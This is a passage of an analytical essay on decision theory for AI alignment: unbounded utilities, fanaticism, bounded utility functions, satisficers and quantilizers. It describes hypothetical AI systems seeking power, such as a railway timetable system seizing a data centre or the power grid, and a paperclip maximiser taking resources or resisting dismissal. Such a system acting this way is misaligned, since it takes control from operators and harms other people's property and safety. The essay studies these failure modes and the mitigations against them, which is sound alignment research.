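De Blanc (2007) had already proved a simpler version in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. In that version, the environment is a function that takes a whole number from the agent and returns a whole number, and the agent's utility depends on the number returned. De Blanc concluded that the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

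One critic tried to refute this with an example. He chose a list of hypotheses in which hypothesis number i has probability 3/4ⁱ and a utility of less than 2ⁱ. The utilities have no upper limit, but their expected value is less than

3 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 3.

The arithmetic is right, but the example breaks one of de Blanc's conditions. His agent must consider every computable function that fits its observations, and the critic had left most of them out. Another reader showed this by taking one of the critic's hypotheses and changing its values for numbers the agent hadn't tried yet. The altered function fitted the same observations, so the agent had to consider it too, and the critic accepted this.

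The exchange shows how much the result depends on the agent's beliefs. An agent limited to the critic's list could have an unbounded utility function without running into the problem. Others complained that people oversell the theorem, partly because it requires that a program be able to calculate a lower bound for each probability. Neither of de Blanc's papers proves that every agent with unbounded utilities is incoherent.

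### Christiano's impossibility results

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano derived contradictions from conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with specified probabilities. He assumed nothing about programs, or even that the agent has a utility function. The weaker of his two main results shows that no preferences can satisfy all three of its conditions.

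- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. More exactly, the agent prefers an even chance of X₂ or X₀ to getting X₁ for certain, an even chance of X₄ or X₀ to getting X₂ for certain, and so on. It also prefers an even chance of X₁ or X₀ to X₀.
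- Dominance: if the agent prefers each prize in one lottery to the corresponding prize in another, and the probabilities match, it prefers the first lottery. The prizes may themselves be lotteries, and there may be infinitely many of them.

Consider a lottery that gives X₀ with probability ½, X₁ with probability ¼, X₂ with probability ⅛, X₄ with probability 1/16, and so on. The same lottery can take place in two stages, as in the right-hand column below.

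| Probability | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | X₀ | even chance of X₀ or X₁ |
| ¼ | X₁ | even chance of X₀ or X₂ |
| ⅛ | X₂ | even chance of X₀ or X₄ |
| … | … | … |

Each outcome has the same overall probability in both versions. For instance, X₀ has a probability of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½ in the two-stage version. But the agent prefers the right-hand prize in every row, so by dominance it prefers the lottery to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

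A defender of unbounded utilities might give up dominance, perhaps by saying that infinitely good lotteries can't be compared. Christiano's stronger result makes this harder because it relies on a weaker form of dominance, which compares lotteries only with a fixed outcome, X₀. If every part of a mixture is better than X₀, the agent must prefer the mixture, and if every part is worse, it must prefer X₀. The result also assumes a sequence of outcomes that are alternately good and bad, each more than twice as important as the last.

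Suppose X₀ is worth 0 and the outcomes are worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. Their contributions are

0.5 − 0.75 + 1.125 − 1.6875 + 2.53125 − …

The same lottery can look better or worse than X₀ depending on how someone groups its prizes. Pairing the terms from the start gives −0.25, −0.5625 and so on, all negative, so the lottery looks worse. Leaving the first term on its own and pairing the rest gives 0.5, 0.375, 0.84375 and so on, all positive, so it looks better.

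Christiano thinks the easiest response is to drop unbounded utilities. For someone whose utilities are unbounded, he suggests no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty, which is a drastic step.

A milder reply is that utilities can be unbounded as long as extreme outcomes are improbable enough, as they were in the failed counterexample. Engineers often work with such quantities. A forecast of next year's delays, for example, might set no upper limit on the total but make very long delays so unlikely that the average is finite. An agent then need only rank lotteries whose expected utility converges. The expected utility of any finite mixture of these lotteries also converges, so the agent can still make ordinary comparisons. The lottery in Christiano's proof is an infinite mixture, and the agent may leave it unranked.

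This reply is coherent, so Christiano's results don't refute every use of unbounded utilities. But it works only if the agent's beliefs meet a strict condition. Christiano doubts that his own beliefs about matters such as the number of happy people in the universe meet it. De Blanc's theorem shows that an agent won't meet it if the agent considers all computable environments, weighs them mainly by simplicity, and has a utility that depends on its perceptions in the way he describes. Saying that the physical universe allows only finitely many outcomes doesn't help much either, because if the agent is sure of that, the best of those outcomes sets a bound on its utility in practice.

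### Trading with an agent that has unbounded utilities

Economists and philosophers often test preferences by asking whether a trader could exploit an agent who has them. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that is certain to leave it worse off than it could have been. The philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs apply this test to gambles that have infinite expected utility even though every prize is finite.

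Suppose an agent holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game, and an honest genie offers to reveal what the ticket will win. The answer might be 64 or 4 million, but it is always finite. The genie then offers to exchange the ticket for a fresh one at a price of 100. The fresh ticket has infinite expected utility even after the agent pays, so the agent accepts the exchange whatever the answer was. It ends up 100 poorer, with an unopened ticket that is no better than its original was before the genie's answer. It could have avoided this loss by declining to listen.

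An agent that foresees this would pay the genie 50 to go away, which is better than losing 100 but means paying to avoid free and accurate information. An agent whose utility has an upper limit of 2²⁰ avoids this problem. A new ticket is worth only 21 to it, so it keeps any ticket it knows will win more than that.

The argument works better as a test of consistency than as a practical warning, since nobody can sell tickets with unlimited prizes. Critics have also questioned the principle behind it. A St Petersburg ticket is worth more than any prize it can pay, so an agent will be disappointed whatever it learns. Perhaps the rules for ordinary gambles should not extend to such tickets. Still, paying to avoid information would be undesirable in an AI system. In the off-switch game, Rob asks Alice because her answer can only improve his decision.

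### AIXI with other goals

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a theoretical model of a very intelligent agent, in 2000. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. No real computer can run it exactly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the rewards with a utility function over the whole history of actions and perceptions. The paper mentions work arguing that the original AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards people gave it, so a version with goals that users can specify may matter for alignment.

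The new version needs a continuous utility function to have an optimal policy. A utility function is continuous in this sense if a long enough beginning of any endless history determines the history's utility to any desired precision. This is unrelated to the continuity axiom for preferences. Wyeth and Hutter's agent has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, so a continuous utility function must be bounded. If utilities had no upper limit, some endless history would have continuations with arbitrarily high utility after every one of its beginnings, so no beginning could determine its utility even approximately.

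Bounding utility doesn't by itself guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5, and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. The utility never exceeds 1, and each policy has a well-defined value. But the agent can always earn more by waiting one more step, and it earns nothing if it waits forever, so no policy is best. Designers would have to rule out such a goal or accept a policy that is good enough but not optimal.

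Designers using the model must also decide what it means when a hypothesis stops making predictions. It could mean that the agent dies, or that the agent doesn't know what happens next, in which case Wyeth and Hutter consider assuming the worst. The choice can change what the agent does. In one example, the agent can take a safe reward of 1 at each step, or try for 2 with a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if ending means death, but 4/3 if ending means ignorance and the worst that could follow is a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

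With their bound, Wyeth and Hutter prove that a very general agent can have a wide range of goals and still have an optimal policy. This fails when expected utility is undefined. They don't claim that the resulting agents would be safe.

### What an undefined expected utility predicts

De Blanc's 2009 theorem shows that an agent cannot rank all policies by finite expected utilities if it gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound and its utility function over perceptions is computably unbounded. Christiano's results rule out preferences that combine unbounded utilities with dominance over infinite mixtures. None of these results covers agents with bounded utility functions, so they don't show that every value specification fails. They do count heavily against finite but unbounded utilities, one of the three options in the stronger case for impossibility.

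The theorems also undermine the claim that an agent of this kind would seek power. Lučiūnas can predict that the timetable system will seize a data centre only if the system ranks seizing it above running the trains. But infinite expected utilities tie, just as infinite payoffs do, and undefined ones can't be compared. The environments in de Blanc's proof give the agent the same perceptions whatever it does, so they contribute equally to every policy's expected utility.

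The prediction would still fail if we subtracted these shared contributions. A similar construction produces some environments that give enormous utility only if the system seizes the data centre, and others that give it only if the system doesn't. The difference in expected utility between the two policies then has infinitely many large positive terms and infinitely many large negative ones, so it has no definite value.

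A real program would still act, because it can't add up infinitely many terms. It might work through a list of hypotheses until it runs out of time. Suppose the timetable system does this, and the numbers below are the advantage of running the trains over seeking power.

| Hypothesis added | Contribution | Total so far | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary railway operations | +90 | 90 | Run the trains |
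| Power leads to 10¹⁵ extra trains, probability 10⁻¹² | −1,000 | −910 | Seek power |
| Obedience leads to 10²⁶ extra trains, probability 10⁻²⁰ | +1,000,000 | 999,090 | Run the trains |
| Power leads to 10⁴¹ extra trains, probability 10⁻³² | −1,000,000,000 | −999,000,910 | Seek power |

The system's choice depends on when it stops calculating, so a faster computer could reverse that choice. Operators who had tested the system for years might see its behavior change completely after a hardware upgrade. This is a serious danger, but it comes from the cut-off and the order of the list, and we can't tell from the theorem how the system's behavior would change.

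A program that estimates expected utility by simulating random futures would behave differently, because it would almost never sample the remote possibilities. In the St Petersburg game, the average prize is typically around 10 over a thousand plays and around 20 over a million. A system that relied on a thousand simulations would probably run the trains sensibly, but might occasionally do something strange when a rare sample came up.

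The standard 64-bit format for computer arithmetic can't store a finite number above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. It turns a utility of a googolplex into infinity and a probability of one in a googolplex into zero, and their product is "not a number". Programmers can avoid this by capping utilities at the largest finite number the format allows. The system then has a bounded utility function, so its expected utilities are finite. But with a bound that high, a one-in-a-googol chance of the best outcome is still worth more than 10²⁰⁰ punctual trains. If gathering power raised that chance even slightly, the system would have a well-defined reason to do it.

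## Whether human values can be given an upper limit

A bound has to be low as well as finite to protect a system from remote payoffs. Suppose the timetable system's utilities run from 0 to 1,000, and a stranger offers it a fantastic reward for a favour that costs 0.01. The system thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. His offer adds at most

0.000000000001 × 1,000 = 0.000000001,

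which is ten million times less than the favour costs, so the system refuses. The stranger can't rescue his offer by adding more zeros to the reward, because its utility can't pass 1,000.

The system still accepts some gambles that are very unlikely to succeed. It would give up 0.01 units of utility for any chance better than about one in 100,000 of going from the worst outcome to the best. Before setting the limit, designers therefore need some idea of which probabilities the system should disregard.

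### Why an aligned system might not be able to use a bound

A defender of Lučiūnas's conclusion can accept this arithmetic and reply that people's values have no such limit. Many people think that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one, however many lives other people have already saved. A bounded system can't value lives this way. For example, if its utility for saving n lives is 1,000 × n ÷ (n + 1,000,000), saving one million lives has a utility of 500, but saving two million has a utility of only about 667.

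| Lives saved | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 500 |
| 1 billion | 999.001 |
| 1 trillion | 999.999 |

This system would rather save a billion people for certain than take a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a trillion, because the second option has an expected utility of only 998.999. Someone who counts every life equally would think this a terrible mistake.

If human values have no upper limit, a system with a bounded utility function misrepresents them. A system that represents them faithfully and maximises expected utility will give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Designers would have to choose between a system that refuses such gambles and one that shares people's values. This is the best argument for the impossibility of alignment that doesn't assume infinite utility, and it depends on whether people's considered values are unlimited.

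### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* begins with a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and the donation would have a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, which raises the same question without infinities. On this view, however small the probability, some finite payoff would make the gamble better than the sure good.

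Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong to him at first, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one of the experiments he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of a false match as when it had a one-in-a-million chance. This is a fair reason for caution, but it also applies to his own first argument, which relies on readers' judgments about very small changes in probability.

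That argument starts with saving one life for certain. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better. Saving vastly more lives than that with a probability of 0.999999² seems better again. If a large enough increase in the number of lives saved always outweighs such a small loss of probability, the steps can continue until the probability of success is arbitrarily small. If preferences are also transitive (whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

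*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) tells a similar story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1 per cent cut in the chance that the ticket works, and he repeats the offer 50,000 times. Suppose the ticket holder is a bounded agent whose utility for happy years is 1,000 × years ÷ (years + 100).

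| Trades made | Happy years | Chance that the ticket works | Expected utility for the bounded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 90.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 906.4 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 994.0 |
| 6 | 1 million | 99.4% | 993.9 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | below 1 in 10²¹ | almost 0 |

An agent that values every year equally makes all the trades and almost certainly dies that night. The bounded agent stops after five trades. It keeps an excellent chance of a very long life but turns down 900,000 extra years to avoid an added risk of about one in a thousand.

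### Recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive properties. Reckless theories imply fanaticism, or something very close to it. Timid theories sometimes imply that no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. Under non-transitive theories, each trade in a series can be better than the one before even though the last is no better than the first. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

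Timid theories have problems beyond the devil's offer. Suppose a raffle gives a one-in-ten chance of activating a device that saves 1,000 people. An engineer proposes changing the device so that it saves 10,000 people 99 times in 100 and 999 people the other time. This looks like a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes, the device saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people 99 times in 100 and nobody the other time. A timid theory can imply that the final device is no better than the original, and therefore that at least one of the changes did not improve it.

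Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit, because extra years of misery don't seem to matter less as they accumulate. If designers put a minus sign in front of the formula for lives saved and applied it to lives lost, a billion certain deaths would score −999.001, and a 99.9 per cent chance of a trillion deaths would score −998.999. The system would choose the second option for a one-in-a-thousand chance that nobody dies.

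Wilkinson objects that the same system's choices change with scale. It prefers a 90 per cent chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but if both numbers of people are 100 million times larger, it prefers the certainty, by 990.1 to 895.5. He thinks this is a mistake, because each life should count the same in both choices. But the only alternative for someone who rejects fanaticism is a sharp cut-off in probability. However close together she wants two probabilities to be, there will be a pair for which no payoff at the lower one is better than even a trivial payoff at the higher one.

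The change of mind at larger scales is easier to defend than he allows. Plenty of people would gamble one life to save two at those odds but refuse to gamble 100 million to save 200 million. On this view, the bounded function represents caution about risk, and each life can still be equally valuable. Beckstead and Thomas reply that the caution has to be extreme. A large enough payoff would still outweigh moderate caution, such as squaring every probability so that one in a trillion counts as one in a trillion trillion.

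### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

A bounded agent's choices can also depend on events that it can't affect. Suppose a system's utility depends on the number of good lives ever lived, calculated with the same formula as for lives saved. It must choose between a programme that will certainly add a million good lives and one with a 60 per cent chance of adding three million. Its choice can depend on how many good lives were lived in ancient Egypt.

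| Good lives in ancient Egypt | Expected utility, certain programme | Expected utility, risky programme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 450 | Certain |
| 10 million | 916.7 | 920.8 | Risky |

The system would have to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before it could choose. Philosophers first used this objection against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, and Wilkinson uses it against people who reject fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that if we could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people, it would be absurd to call this trivial because wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies.

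Someone might try to escape by insisting that a known, fixed amount of past value must never affect a choice. Wilkinson replies with what he calls the Indology objection, after the study of Indian history and culture. Suppose an agent thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving some enormous number of people is no better than saving one person for certain. The agent is also very unsure how much good and bad there was in the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. If this uncertainty has the right form and spans millions of lives' worth of value in either direction, saving one more life hardly changes the chance that the world's total value passes any given level. If the long shot could save enough people, it gives at least as good a chance of passing each level as saving one person does, and a better chance for some levels.

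This relation is called stochastic dominance, and few decision theorists would deny that an agent should prefer the dominant option. So the agent must prefer the long shot. Yet it can predict that if it spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how much value had existed there, it would stop preferring the long shot, whatever the answer was.

An agent that maximises the expected value of a bounded utility function never has this second problem. It ranks options by averaging over everything it might learn, so it can't prefer an option now that it would later reject no matter what it learned. But if its utility depends on the total value in the world, as in the table, it usually faces the simpler objection about Egypt.

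### The same principles against fanaticism

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Jeffrey Sanford Russell shows that the general principles behind these arguments also count against fanaticism. The argument about galaxies seems to rely on separability, the principle that events two options leave unchanged can't affect which is better. Russell adapts a proof that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

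Let w be the number of happy lives won in a St Petersburg game (2, 4, 8 and so on). Lottery W gives w happy lives. Lotteries X and Y depend on both w and an extra coin toss.

| Extra coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | w | 1 | 2w − 1 | 2w |
| Tails | w | 2w − 1 | 1 | 2w |

X gives 1 life with probability ½, 3 with probability ¼, 7 with probability ⅛ and so on. W gives one more life than X at each of these probabilities, so W is better than X, and by the same reasoning it is better than Y. Separability then implies that having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there. But both combinations produce 2w lives however the coins land, where w is the number of lives W produces.

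A supporter of fanaticism can restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle avoids the contradiction, and Russell shows that it still supports fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance and an assumption about trading off value between places. But he doubts that anyone has a reason to accept only the restricted principle. If far-off events are irrelevant, they should be irrelevant however many outcomes a gamble has.

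The Indology objection has a similar problem. It assumes that an agent shouldn't prefer an option now if it would not prefer that option after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer turned out to be. Fanatical agents also violate this principle, for much the same reason that an agent with unbounded utilities would pay the genie to keep quiet about its St Petersburg ticket. A closely related principle, together with standard axioms, leads to maximising expected utility with a bounded utility function. So some reasons for a bound have nothing to do with making machines safe.

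Russell also describes a bounded agent that can make decisions without studying ancient Egypt. It adds two bounded scores, one for the part of the world near it and one for everything far away. Ancient Egypt contributes the same amount to every option, so it never changes a choice. The drawback is that either score can approach its limit. Once the distant score does, no improvement far away can make up for a large loss nearby. This would be awkward in a complete moral theory but seems quite tolerable in a machine that works in only one place.

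Another of Russell's examples uses a single scale on which n happy lives have a utility of −2⁻ⁿ. Utility never rises above 0, and adding b happy lives to every outcome divides every utility by 2ᵇ, so the ranking stays the same. If unhappy lives count as negative values of n, ten of them have a utility of −1,024 and forty have a utility of about −1.1 trillion. An agent using this scale would accept ten unhappy lives for certain to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of forty, so it is fanatical about losses even though it is timid about gains. Russell also proves a more general result, that several plausible principles together imply fanaticism about gains or about losses, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident yet about which principle to give up.

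### Discounting tiny probabilities

A different response leaves values unlimited and treats very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and philosophers including Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it.

In its simple form, the rule of ignoring very unlikely outcomes depends on how finely the agent describes them. Suppose the agent ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and someone offers it a free ticket in a lottery where each of ten million tickets wins a slightly different car. The agent is certain to win a car, but each particular car falls below the threshold, so the ticket seems worthless. Beckstead and Thomas propose a better version called tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. It then values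 the ticket sensibly. But a catastrophe less likely than the threshold can only break ties, however many people would die. Beckstead and Thomas count this as an especially extreme form of timidity.

Supporters also have to explain why ignoring a small probability is reasonable. Nicholas Smith argues that practical rules must tolerate small errors, so an agent may treat a probability close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that this rule would need a tolerance as well. An agent that may ignore probabilities below some small number ε may then ignore those below 2ε, and then 3ε, until it may ignore everything.

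Monton argues that people live only once, so although a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success might be worthwhile on average over trillions of attempts, nobody lives long enough to make them. Wilkinson finds this somewhat persuasive for choices about one's own life but much less so for moral choices, because the state of the world depends on decisions by countless people. The same reply applies to software that runs in many places at once. If a railway system makes ten million decisions a year, each with a one-in-two-million risk of a fatal crash, and it ignores risks below a threshold of one in a million, it will ignore every one of those risks even though it should expect about five fatal crashes a year.

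*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a blog post replying to the devil's paradox, takes a more relaxed view. It recommends setting decision theory aside when it leads to paradox and deciding without it, as people did for most of history. This is reasonable advice for people, who have other ways to decide, but designers who want a machine to follow it must still determine when the machine should stop using decision theory and what it should do instead.

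### Uncertainty about morality

A designer may favour bounded values without being certain that they are correct. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) examines a well-known rule for acting under this uncertainty. The agent scores each option by how strong the reasons for it are according to each moral theory, weights each score by its confidence in that theory, and chooses the option with the highest total. In one example, the agent is one-third confident in Kant's ethics and two-thirds confident in utilitarianism, and could tell a lie to avoid a little social awkwardness. Honesty scores 10 and the lie −100 under Kant's theory, while they score 1 and 2 under utilitarianism. Honesty gets a total of (⅓ × 10) + (⅔ × 1) = 4 and the lie gets −32, so the agent tells the truth even though it thinks lying is probably right.

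The rule lets theories with high stakes overrule more probable ones. Suppose a machine is 99.9 per cent confident in a theory with a limit of 1,000, and 0.1 per cent confident in one that counts every life as 1 without limit. The stranger returns and promises to save 10²⁰ lives. At a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is honest, the unlimited theory adds

0.001 × 10⁻¹² × 10²⁰ = 100,000

to the case for doing the favour, which still costs 0.01. If the machine's confidence in the unlimited theory were only one in a billion, that theory would still add 0.1, or ten times the cost.

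Beckstead and Thomas argue that under such an approach, any confidence at all in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless. Baker concludes that bounding some theories doesn't help if the agent takes even one unbounded theory seriously, and he doubts that anyone can rule out every unbounded theory. It seems coherent, after all, to think that one person's welfare matters just as much no matter how many other people exist.

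The same thing could happen to a machine that is learning what people want. If Rob, the assistant in the off-switch game, gives even a small probability to the hypothesis that Alice's values are unlimited, that hypothesis could dominate his estimate of what she wants him to do.

Baker regards this as a reason to doubt the rule, and some rival rules aren't fanatical. The rule also needs a common scale for comparing Kant's scores with a utilitarian's, and it is far from obvious that one exists. Supporters have suggested rescaling the theories statistically so that none can dominate, but Baker objects that decisions would then stop responding properly to how much is at stake. Designers could instead apply the limit last, to the combined score. If that score always lies between −1,000 and 1,000, the stranger's offer is again worth almost nothing, whatever probabilities the machine assigns to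 ethical theories. Someone who accepts the unlimited theory would object that it then has less influence than the original rule requires.

### Whether superintelligences will be fanatical

*Fanaticism in AI*, Jake's 2021 essay from a Stanford research fellowship, applies Wilkinson's arguments to machines. Jake argues that an agent that follows instrumental rationality will be fanatical, and that superintelligences will be fanatical because they will follow it. He adds that they may be more prone to fanaticism than people, because they will know the probabilities more accurately. He thinks their fanatical choices could turn out well or badly, and that this is reason enough for concern.

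The first premise is false on his own definition. He describes instrumental rationality as maximising expected utility, and an agent with a bounded utility function can do that without being fanatical. A commenter made almost this point beneath the essay. He didn't think bounded utility functions were so bad compared with the alternatives, and he warned against assuming that machines would share human intuitions about which utility functions are acceptable. He concluded that superintelligent AIs will probably either have bounded utility functions or be fanatical.

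Jake agreed that this was possible, but said that it is hard to choose a bound that isn't arbitrary, and that the problems with denying fanaticism might be worse than fanaticism itself. He also leaned towards expecting fanatical machines to be more common than bounded ones, but said he had nothing to support this. An arbitrary limit is a serious problem for a theory of what is good. But engineers often choose arbitrary limits that are still useful, such as a speed limit of 100 when 99 would have worked as well.

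The commenter's two possibilities, bounded utility and fanaticism, cover every agent that maximises expected utility over payoffs of any finite size. But an agent that discounts small probabilities or has non-transitive preferences can avoid both.

### Unintuitive specifications and unsafe ones

The debate over fanaticism comes close to showing that no way of ranking gambles matches all our intuitions. Lučiūnas concludes that no value specification is safe, which is a different claim, because a system can conflict with our intuitions without hurting anyone. For example, the bounded agent with the devil's ticket was timid, but it kept a 99.5 per cent chance of living for 100,000 years. A system that consulted an Egyptologist before choosing a health programme would be ridiculous, but people could still switch it off.

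Some violations would be dangerous, as with the system that preferred a probable trillion deaths to a certain billion because its lower limit was badly placed. But to conclude that alignment is impossible, someone would have to show that every bounded specification has a fault like this, and that the fault would affect choices the system might really face. Wilkinson, Beckstead and Thomas, and Russell don't try to show this. They ask which gambles are better, whereas how a bounded machine behaves and goes wrong depends on its design.

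The conflict among intuitions also weakens the objection that a bounded system misrepresents human values. Suppose a woman counts every life equally, thinks a large enough gain is always worth a slightly greater risk, and would never pay the mugger. If her preferences are transitive, she can't hold all of these views without exception, so no machine could represent them all. An aligned system only has to act as she intends in the choices it faces, and if she wants it to refuse the mugger, a bounded system can do that. Someone who accepts fanaticism might want a machine that takes the long shot, and that machine would be aligned with him even though it would endanger everyone whose life it risked.

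## Agent designs that ignore remote payoffs, and how they fail

A bounded utility function lets a machine refuse the mugger, but it doesn't limit the resources the machine will use. Suppose a system's utility is 1 if at least one paperclip exists and 0 otherwise. It makes a paperclip, locks it in a drawer, and is then 99.999 per cent sure that a paperclip exists. A thief may still have emptied the drawer, or the system's camera may be faulty. A warehouse of spares, a team of guards and a new data centre to check the camera images might raise its confidence to 99.9999 per cent. That would add only 0.000009 to its expected utility, but the system has no other use for its resources, so it makes these changes and looks for further improvements.

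The mugger failed because doing him the favour would have reduced the system's utility. The paperclip system's utility doesn't count electricity, money or other people's property, so any gain justifies using them up. The timetable system has the same fault if its utility is just the share of tomorrow's trains that run on time. A one-in-100,000 risk of a power cut would give it a reason to take over the electricity grid tonight. The pessimists have a point here, because the loss of control in step 4 can happen without infinite or even large utilities.

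Designers could penalise the system for the resources it uses. If every $1,000 it spends lowers its utility by 0.0001, the extra certainty is worth at most $90, so it wouldn't buy the guards or the data centre. But the penalty covers only the resources the designers thought to list. A system penalised for using electricity might still take over somebody's unguarded server, because that carries no penalty.

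A bid for power can also backfire. Suppose a successful bid would make a paperclip certain, while a failed one would leave only an even chance that any paperclip survived. A system that is already 99.999 per cent sure of having a paperclip should make the bid only if it is more than 99.998 per cent likely to succeed. The bound therefore discourages risky bids, but it doesn't protect against a system that can act quietly or with overwhelming force.

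### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level, instead of looking for the best one. If the level is 0.99, buying a box of paperclips is good enough, but so is filling a city with paperclip vaults, and the system chooses whichever plan its search finds first. A satisficer that considered ordinary plans first might be fairly safe, but that safety would come from the search order rather than the satisficing rule.

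Writing a program that maximises the chance of a paperclip would also be good enough, and a skilled programmer might easily find that plan. Setting the level in paperclips doesn't help either. An agent that maximises its chance of having at least 100 paperclips has the same reason to hire guards as the agent that wanted one.

Other designs change the decision rule or the agent's preferences. It helps to ask separately whether a design is a coherent way to choose, whether a system using it would be safe, and whether anyone could train such a system, because a design can do well on one question and badly on the others.

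### Quantilizers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it searches for the best option. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it as drawing an action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, sorted by expected utility. The base distribution assigns a probability to each action, and the designers have some reason to trust it.

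Suppose the base distribution for the timetable system is the plans that experienced railway dispatchers would make, and one in a million of these plans is catastrophic. The system ranks the plans by punctuality and picks at random from the best 1 per cent. In the worst case, every catastrophic plan is in that group, perhaps because trains that ignore red signals are more punctual. Catastrophic plans then make up one in 10,000 of the group, up from one in a million overall.

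The same reasoning applies to any action. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution can multiply an action's probability, and therefore the expected harm, by at most 1/q. The table assumes that a catastrophe costs $1 billion and that other plans do no harm.

| Fraction q | Highest possible chance of a catastrophic plan | Highest possible expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the dispatchers) | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
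| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| 0.000001 | certain | $1 billion |

This directly answers step 3. If the system assigns infinite expected utility to seizing a data centre, that plan ranks first. But if dispatchers would make such a plan one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most one time in 10 million. This limit applies even if every plan has infinite expected utility and the ranking is meaningless.

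The limit on expected harm can fail if harms are unbounded. The dispatchers' own plans might risk a St Petersburg series of ever worse and ever rarer accidents, with infinite total expected harm. A hundred times that is still infinite, so the limit would exclude nothing. To use it, designers need reason to believe that the trusted actions have a finite and fairly small expected harm, and someone who takes infinite outcomes seriously can't assume that. But the limit on probability still holds, so the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as a dispatcher to choose a catastrophic plan, however bad the plan is. People who are content to let dispatchers run the railway despite these remote risks may find that acceptable.

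The limit applies to each choice separately, so risk accumulates over many choices. If each decision carries a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 decisions is 63 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for the dispatchers. The increase in risk can also multiply across steps, so a disaster that takes ten unusual steps in a row can become ten billion times as likely if the system uses q = 0.1 at every step. Applying the rule once to a whole year's plan avoids this, but dispatchers may then have to produce the whole plan before the system can use it.

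*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Accepting more risk seems to improve performance, so designers will be tempted to keep accepting more until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the related question of when a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

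A quantilizer's safety depends almost entirely on whether the distribution it samples from can be trusted. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization among the decision rules it analyses, using a uniform distribution over the options. An agent might face four possible outcomes, three of which require it to stay switched on. If every ranking of the four is equally likely, the best outcome requires staying on three times in four. The same is true of an outcome picked at random from the best two, so choosing less carefully makes the agent no more likely to switch off. The dispatchers' plans are a better distribution to start from because dispatchers rarely try to make themselves impossible to dismiss.

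Engineers can already approximate a quantilizer. If a language model writes 100 plans and a scoring program keeps the best, no plan is more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the model wrote only one. The model supplies the base distribution, so it matters whether its plans are as trustworthy as a dispatcher's.

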